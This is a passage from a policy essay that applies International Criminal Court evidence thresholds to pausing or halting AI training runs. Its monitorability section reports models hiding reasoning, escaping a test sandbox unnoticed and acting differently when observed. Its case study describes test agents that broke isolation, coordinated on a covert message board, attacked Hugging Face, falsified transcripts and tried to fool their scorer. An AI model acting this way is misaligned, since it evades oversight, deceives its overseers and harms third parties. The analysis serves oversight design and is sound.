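- **Pause:** M is 200 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 40,200, and F is 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 100. The threshold is 100/40,300, or about 0.25 per cent.
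- **Inquiry:** M is 20 + 0.8 × 40,200 = 32,180, and F is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. The threshold is 11/32,191, or about 0.03 per cent.

| Response | Steps alone, halt M = 500 | Steps alone, halt M = 50,000 | Steps linked, halt M = 500 | Steps linked, halt M = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Pause | 20% | 20% | 14% | 0.25% |
| Halt | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

The thresholds rise again from inquiry to halt, but each is far lower than in the first version of the example. Most of the good a halt would do counts in favor of opening an inquiry, and the harm from mistaken halts counts only slightly against it, because few safe runs reach the halt stage.

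This depends on the early steps separating dangerous runs from safe ones. If eight in ten safe runs also moved on at each step, all three thresholds would be about 1 per cent, and the stages would serve little purpose.

An inquiry threshold of 0.03 per cent is about one chance in 3,000, which is another reason to send routine questions to every frontier developer without any threshold. A halt threshold of 1 per cent would in practice put the burden on the developer to prove that the danger was smaller. Both figures are far below what the Court's phrases suggest to most lawyers, since the American judges in the surveys put even "reasonable suspicion" at 30 or 40 per cent on average.

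### Whether the thresholds should rise

Kaplow doubts that later stages should always require more proof. By the end of a trial, the parties have already spent the money that an earlier dismissal would have saved. A court could therefore sensibly require stronger evidence to start an expensive trial than to find against the defendant at its end.

That argument is weaker for AI. Kaplow's basic model assumes that the final penalty is a payment, which transfers money without destroying anything. A halt destroys value by leaving equipment idle or delaying a useful AI model. Since most of the loss comes with the last step, the case for rising thresholds is stronger here than in an American civil suit.

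He also points out that a very strict final stage can make the earlier ones a waste of money, because finding a danger is worth less if nobody can act on it. Suppose drafters required proof beyond reasonable doubt that a run was dangerous, and only one in a hundred of the dangerous runs that reached a pause could meet that standard. Even if the standard prevented every mistaken halt, the threshold for a pause would rise from 0.25 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the threshold for an inquiry from 0.03 per cent to about 1 per cent.

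### What more evidence is worth

Information is valuable to the overseeing body only if it might change a decision. With the earlier, milder costs of 500 for either mistake, the halt threshold is 50 per cent. The panel would therefore let a run with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous continue, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 500 = 150.

Now suppose a test can flag eight in ten dangerous runs, but also one in ten safe ones. If the panel halts the run only when the test flags it, the expected cost is:

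0.3 × 0.2 × 500 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 500 = 65

The test is therefore worth 150 − 65 = 85 to the panel. If the chance of danger were already 95 per cent, the test would be worth nothing, because even a clean result would lower that chance only to about 81 per cent, and the panel would still halt the run.

Kaplow recommends starting with the steps that reveal the most for their cost, since a bad enough result can end the case before anyone pays for the rest. For an AI agreement, this means checking power readings before sending inspectors.

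#### The cost of waiting

Pausing the run during the test wastes 50 if the run is safe, so the expected loss from pausing is 0.7 × 50 = 35. The test is worth 85, so it is still worth doing.

The panel could instead let the run continue during the test, but then the developer might finish the model and copy it elsewhere before the result arrived. If c is the chance of this happening with a dangerous run, the extra expected cost is 120 × c, counting only the dangerous runs that the test would have caught. A pause is better when 120 × c is more than 35, that is, when c is above about 29 per cent.

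This quantifies the requirement that a pause, like an arrest, appear necessary. The cost of a provisional measure also grows with time, as it did during Gbagbo's seven years in custody. If the cost rises steadily, a pause with an expected cost of 35 over two weeks would cost about 110 over 45 days, which is more than the test is worth.

### Projects that nobody starts

Some of the harm from false alarms never appears in the overseeing body's records. In Kaplow's model, people go ahead with an activity only if they expect to gain more from it than they will lose through the legal system. Easier investigations deter harmful activities but also "chill" harmless ones.

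A company might expect to gain 5.5 units from a harmless model for designing medicines. If a lower inquiry threshold raised its expected cost of answering questions and waiting out mistaken pauses from 5 units to 6, it would drop the project. The overseeing body would record no false alarm, but patients would still lose the medicines. Kaplow notes that drug approval both blocks particular drugs and influences which drugs companies try to develop. AI training rules would probably affect models in both ways too.

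False alarms can even make developers less careful. Economic theory predicts that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because people have a reason to obey the law only if obeying it makes punishment less likely (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012, *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*).

In the invented example, an inquiry leads to a halt for 64 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of safe ones, so a developer can cut its chance of a halt by 63 percentage points by making its run safe. Halting 11 per cent of safe runs would reduce that advantage by ten points, as would halting only 54 per cent of dangerous ones.

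### What the formula leaves out

#### Disputed probabilities

The formula compares p with a threshold, but p must be estimated separately, and that estimate depends partly on what the decision-maker believed before seeing the evidence. In Günther's example, the threshold is 90 per cent, and a judge who initially puts the probability of guilt at 13 per cent convicts, while one who starts at 12 per cent acquits on the same evidence.

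Günther solves this by setting the starting probability at one minus the threshold, so a 90 per cent threshold means starting at 10 per cent. This works as a presumption of innocence because on his account the threshold is always above one half. If the halt threshold were 1 per cent, the same rule would make the panel start at 99 per cent and halt every run before seeing any evidence.

People's initial estimates of the risk from AI differ much more than those of the two judges, so two people could agree on every cost and still disagree about nearly every run. Suppose both set the threshold for halting a run at a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Someone who thinks a typical frontier run has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster would halt all of them. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would first want evidence about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous run as from a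 safe one.

#### Costs that fall on different people

F and M also don't show who is harmed. A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a missed danger could harm people in countries that have no AI industry.

Jellema describes a study of restraints in psychiatric hospitals that shows how much this can affect people's answers. The typical former patient thought one needless use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when they were needed. The typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. Under the basic rule, the patients' answer gives a threshold of 99.3 per cent and the doctors' answer gives 12.5 per cent. An average of the two would satisfy neither group. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would face the same problem, because the ones with leading AI companies would bear most of F.

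#### Rights

Some people think that certain protections should not depend on a calculation at all. Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that mathematical methods conflict with other important values of the trial, and that this would rule out their general use even if they made verdicts more accurate. The MIT notes raise the worry that a judge who only added up costs might convict someone he knew to be innocent if the conviction did enough good, perhaps by preventing a riot.

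This is a strong objection to using the formula for punishment, and another reason to keep proof beyond reasonable doubt there. The objection is much weaker for a pause or a halt, because a company has no right to run a dangerous experiment on everyone else.

#### Accusations made for advantage

The threshold also affects what evidence people bring. Kaplow warns that if cases continue on almost no information, more people will bring groundless cases. He also notes that governments sometimes use investigations against political opponents and can do great damage even if they later drop the case.

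Suppose insiders report eight in ten dangerous runs and one in ten safe ones. A report then makes danger considerably more likely. But if rivals learn that any report triggers an inquiry and start reporting eight in ten safe runs too, a report is no longer evidence of danger. The overseeing body could guard against this by giving little weight to accusations that lack the evidence a real breach would normally leave, such as unusual power use. It should not do this when the developer controls all such evidence, because its absence then proves very little.

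### Which estimates would settle the dispute

The cost of an inquiry hardly affects its threshold, since any serious danger makes that threshold low. Much of the cost of a pause is easy to estimate. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 50,000 chips for 14 days costs about $34 million. The lead a company loses to its rivals is harder to price, but most of that loss would disappear if the pause also applied to them.

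People disagree most about the costs of a halt. Amodei expects great benefits from powerful AI and fears that authoritarian states will build it first, so his F is large. The superintelligence treaty's drafters expect human extinction, so their M is enormous. Measurement won't settle all of this; for example, people who count the loss of future generations will put M far higher than people who count only those alive today.

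It is easier to estimate what share of the harm a halt would prevent, and M measures only that share. If rivals would build the same model a few months later, a halt might prevent just 1 per cent of the expected harm. An M of 50,000 would then fall to 500, and the threshold would rise from 1 per cent back to 50 per cent. Two people who agree on how terrible a disaster would be could therefore want very different thresholds if only one of them expects other countries to comply.

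A halt by one country alone would therefore need stronger evidence than a halt under an agreement that bound every country able to train such models. The drafters could estimate this part of M by looking at who has joined, how many advanced chips lie outside the agreement and how quickly an outsider could catch up.

Evaluators would also need to know how well each step separates dangerous runs from safe ones. The figures of eight in ten and one in ten are invented, but the thresholds depend heavily on them. Evaluators could estimate the rate of false alarms by testing older models that have proved harmless in use. Estimating how many dangerous models they would miss is much harder, because they have few known examples to test.

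## Whether the evidence could be gathered in time and trusted

A threshold is little use if the evidence arrives after the developer has finished the model, or if nobody believes it. The Court has had both problems. Its investigations take years and depend on governments for access, and some of its witnesses took bribes. An AI agreement would have to deal with models that change much faster than the evidence in a war crimes case and that may behave differently when observed.

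### How much changes while a panel waits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

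At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 3.6). The table shows this growth over some of the Court's intervals.

| Step at the Court | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Duterte: application for a warrant to its issue | 25 days | 1.2 times |
| Kenya: request to investigate to permission | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| El Hishri: first appearance to confirmation of charges | 7.5 months | 4 times |
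| Duterte: warrant to confirmation of charges | 13.5 months | 14 times |
| Al Bashir: application to the warrant for genocide | 24 months | 100 times |
| Duterte: permission to investigate to warrant | 3.5 years | 3,000 times |

A trend this steep may not last long enough for the last two rows to be reliable forecasts. But even the confirmation of charges against El Hishri, which was quick for the Court, took long enough for two doublings.

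The judges account for only part of the delay. They needed 25 days for Duterte's warrant because the Prosecution brought them a finished file, which had taken years to assemble. An AI body could also act quickly if it already had the chip records, power readings and test results when a suspicion arose, but it would probably be too late if it had to start collecting them then.

A paused model does not improve while the panel deliberates, although its competitors do, so the delay before the pause is the dangerous one. In the illustrative scheme, an inquiry could last 60 days and an inspection another 30. Over those 90 days, the time horizon of the best models would grow by about three-quarters, and many training runs would finish. The two time limits therefore only make sense as maximums, and the scheme needs its emergency route to a pause.

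*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias, that METR's harder tasks had stronger human testers. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

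That matters for any trigger tied to a capability level. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. If a treaty required a pause once a model's horizon passed 100 hours, the pause might come four months early or late, even if everyone followed the rules.

Investigators can also use AI to work faster. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. An inspectorate would need to arrange suitable models beforehand.

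### Getting in

The Rome Statute obliges member states to cooperate with the Court, but the Court can do little when one refuses. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although the Court had issued a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The judges found that Mongolia had broken its duty to cooperate and reported the breach to the other member states.

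An AI body would start with one advantage, because a data centre big enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide. But satellite images of the building do not show what the chips inside are computing.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether states could check each other's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split training between many small data centres and that algorithms would improve quickly. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where software could analyse confidential records without exposing them.

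Five years is a long time at the current pace of AI development. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as power use, chip sales and site visits. Its drafters should set thresholds that this evidence can meet.

#### Proving that something is absent

Harack and colleagues list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties. If a government claims to have no secret data centres, finding one disproves the claim, but no number of clean inspections can prove it.

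Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a hidden cluster, and one of them does. If inspectors visit 20 at random each year, the most the superintelligence treaty draft allows, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a year. If power records narrow the list to 50 buildings, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Better leads help far more than a few extra visits, but inspectors would still probably miss the cluster that year.

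Putting the burden of proof on a government therefore works badly if it has to prove that it is hiding nothing, and better if it has to account for chips that others know it bought. Inspectors can check a claim such as "These 40,000 chips are in this building, and here are their logs." A government that cannot say where 10,000 of its chips went has given them reasonable grounds to look further. The method fails for chips that nobody recorded.

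The Prosecutor at the Court has to prove that something happened, so a lack of evidence favours the accused. Under an AI agreement, finding no evidence of a violation might mean that a country is complying or that inspectors have looked in the wrong places.

#### Lessons from arms control

The most useful example in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

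Daley expects the same argument over AI, with the further complication that records showing whether a training run stayed under a limit can also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, or how a company organises its most valuable work. A government that fears spying shares less, which makes its rival more suspicious and leads it to demand more access. AI tools make this worse because they can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when shared. He wants monitoring systems that give inspectors only the answer they need and let the inspected side check what else was collected.

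He also points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied gives "information, not a warning". The Court can accept late evidence because a conviction still serves a purpose ten years after a massacre, but ordering a halt achieves very little once the developer has copied the finished model.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used institutional inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

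Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for AI, with site visits when something looks wrong. They report that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly one per facility every five months. At that rate, a developer could begin and finish a training run between two visits, which supports the case for continuous monitoring.

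They also found that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected cheat has a powerful patron. They propose that an unexplained jump in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The Prosecutor's power to act without a referral serves much the same purpose at the Court.

#### Access by invitation

Outsiders currently study frontier developers mostly on the developers' terms. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

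The reason is fair, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence shows. A panel deciding on a halt should not have to rely on someone else's account. It could read the full evidence in private, as ICC judges do with protected witnesses, and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

### What a test result is worth

Even with full access, inspectors need evidence that means what it appears to mean. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

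One such property is that models usually write out their reasoning, so a monitor can read it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. That works less well if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

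The researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only models given this instruction, so it does not estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. An unnamed newer model did so in 32 per cent.

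The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of episodes in which Mythos refused to try. Counting those, it succeeded unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes. The test used a pre-release version with safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result is still worrying for an overseeing body, because a developer might well refuse to share its models' reasoning with foreign inspectors, who could then examine only the actions.

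#### When a model recognises the test

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. This makes a passed test much weaker evidence, but affects a failed one far less. In the earlier example, the test flagged eight in ten dangerous runs and one in ten safe ones, so a clean result lowered the chance of danger from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent.

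If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test flags only four in ten of them. A clean result then leaves a 22 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a flag raises that chance to 63 per cent rather than 77. Evaluators could still use a failed test to justify a pause, but a developer could no longer use a pass as strong evidence of safety.

Test results also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during a cybersecurity test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A developer could therefore truthfully report the low figure while an inspector truthfully reported the high one, so an agreement would have to specify the conditions.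 For a decision about training, the high figure is usually the relevant one, because the model runs without the public product's safeguards at that stage.

#### Altered records

Courts have long experience with forged documents, but suspects seldom write the logs that investigators rely on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the break-in had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

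According to OpenAI's report, none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may describe different records, but a panel would need to know which records to trust before relying on either. It should prefer evidence that the model cannot reach, such as power readings or network logs that a separate organisation holds.

Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read, with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A tribunal could accept such an analysis as a reason to inspect, but people should check the key passages before any stronger response.

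### Who should decide

Judges have the most practice at deciding whether evidence meets a threshold. But they would depend heavily on experts to tell them whether a laboratory test exaggerated a model's abilities, and many of the best experts work for the developers.

A technical body would understand the evidence sooner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a neutral secretariat's findings to be harder for governments to dismiss as political. They also see a problem with hiring, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to stop its training run. Technical experts also cannot settle how large a risk is acceptable, which was the real disagreement in 1963.

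A political council has more authority to answer that question, and its members can put pressure on a country that ignores a halt. But governments vote with their allies, and if a council had to approve each inspection, the countries with the most advanced AI would probably have the most allies on it.

#### Sanctions on the Court's officials

The Court's experience shows that formal independence does not protect decision-makers from pressure. In 2025 the United States sanctioned eight of its judges and three of its prosecutors, including judges who had allowed the Afghanistan investigation and judges who had approved the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. Such sanctions freeze any assets the person has in the United States and forbid Americans from doing business with them, and foreign banks often close their accounts too. Russia put the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, on a wanted list after the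 Court issued its warrant for Putin in 2023.

The Court has not visibly backed down under the pressure, since the warrants for Netanyahu, Gallant and Putin all survived it. This is only modest reassurance, because nobody can observe the applications a prosecutor decided not to make, or know how the next judge will vote after seeing a colleague lose a bank account.

An AI body would be more exposed to retaliation than the ICC. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and either government could punish an official who halted a training run. A panel could keep individual votes secret, and member states could promise to protect panelists' salaries and bank accounts, but neither measure would make a superpower obey the panel's decisions.

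The drafters could also reduce the number of new decisions that must be made under pressure. Article 16 of the Rome Statute is a good model. It lets the UN Security Council suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time, but only by passing a resolution. An early draft would have required the Council's consent for many prosecutions, giving each permanent member a veto over them. Under the final text, a permanent member can veto a suspension but not a prosecution.

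For AI, that suggests giving each body a different job. Governments would agree on the triggers in advance. A technical inspectorate would establish the facts and, when a trigger occurred, start inspections and short pauses. An independent panel, including lawyers and engineers, would decide on longer pauses and halts. A political council could lift a measure by a large majority, but if it did nothing, the measure would stand.

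### The Hugging Face break-in, stage by stage

The events of summer 2026 test the illustrative scheme. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that found and used an improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

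The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's disclosure and the independent investigation. The thresholds and responses are the author's judgements, based on an assumed agreement that covers testing as well as training, treats an escape from a test environment as a serious danger, and requires a developer to tell the overseeing body what it knows immediately.

| Date in 2026 | What someone knew | Threshold met (author's judgement) | Response allowed (author's judgement) | What happened |
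|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden access to the internet | Reasonable basis to proceed | Inquiry | Six weeks later, the leaders in charge of incidents still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to test agents that were misusing an internal service to communicate and to reach other systems | Reasonable grounds to believe | Inspection | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
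| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service | Reasonable grounds, and a pause appears necessary | Pause | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know which model was behind it | Reasonable basis, with no suspect | Inquiry to all frontier developers | OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day whether the incident affected OpenAI's own data |
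| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI back to ExploitGym | Reasonable grounds, and a pause appears necessary | Pause | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials, a server name and an outside account matched in both companies' investigations | Substantial grounds to believe | Longer pause | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |
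| 26 August | Independent investigators published their findings | Beyond reasonable doubt that the agents broke in, but not that later runs would be dangerous | Hearing on a halt, with a lower threshold for danger | OpenAI had stopped training the main model on 25 July |

The judgement about 5 July matters most, because a pause in the tests would have stopped the agents before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. It is also the most open to dispute. OpenAI had found the compromised service, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, as a company normally would after a human intrusion. A panel might have accepted those repairs and let the tests resume.

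The repairs arguably dealt with the weakness but left in place agents that had shown they would look for a way out. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. This is easier to see afterwards, and OpenAI itself accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nobody has published how many similar alerts at AI companies turned out to be harmless, and a body that paused tests after every alert might stop a lot of useful security work.

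A panel working at the Court's best speed would still have ruled too late. The judges took 25 days to decide on Duterte's warrant. At that pace, an application made on 5 July would have produced an order on 30 July, and even one made on 27 June would have produced an order on 22 July. Only a pause that takes effect before the hearing, as in the illustrative scheme, would have come in time.

A slow inquiry in May might still have helped. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, with access to the service where earlier agents had left messages. An inquiry opened on 26 May, with 14 days for a written answer, would have ended its first round on 9 June. A truthful answer could have led OpenAI to clear out the messages before that training began. This is a good argument for a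 very low first threshold, which one engineer's observation would have met.

#### What outsiders could have known

Without a duty to report, an overseeing body would have known nothing until 16 July. Even then, Hugging Face could describe the attack but not name the developer, so the body would have had what the Court calls a situation, but no case. It would have had no evidence against OpenAI until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Every earlier threshold in the table depends on information that only OpenAI had.

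OpenAI's knowledge was also patchy. A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again in late June, but the leaders in charge of incidents still did not understand its importance in early July. A reporting duty that applied only to what senior managers knew would not have covered either sighting. The duty should start when any employee with relevant responsibilities learns the facts.

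The independent investigation came 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is quick by the Court's standards. But OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on its premises, and their remit excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own response. A court would not accept an investigator who needed the suspect's goodwill to get the next case. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but that they stand by their conclusions.

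Their access was still good enough for them to reach a different conclusion about the motive. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the answers better would not fix the problem, because the agents could still try to fool the scoring system. Investigators had to infer purpose from conduct, as with Al Bashir's intent, but here they could also read much of the agents' reasoning.

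METR now wants independent investigators to have much more access after such incidents. According to The Decoder, this would include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. An agreement could legally require that access once the evidence met the reasonable grounds standard.

#### A pause within 30 minutes

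OpenAI has since adopted a faster and stricter rule than any at the Court. A severe alert from its monitors pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it causes little disruption because most such pauses should be short. No international panel could act in half an hour, so an agreement could instead require developers to have such a rule and to report each severe alert. Inspectors could check the records to see whether staff had stopped the work. The model would already be stopped when the panel decided whether the work could resume.
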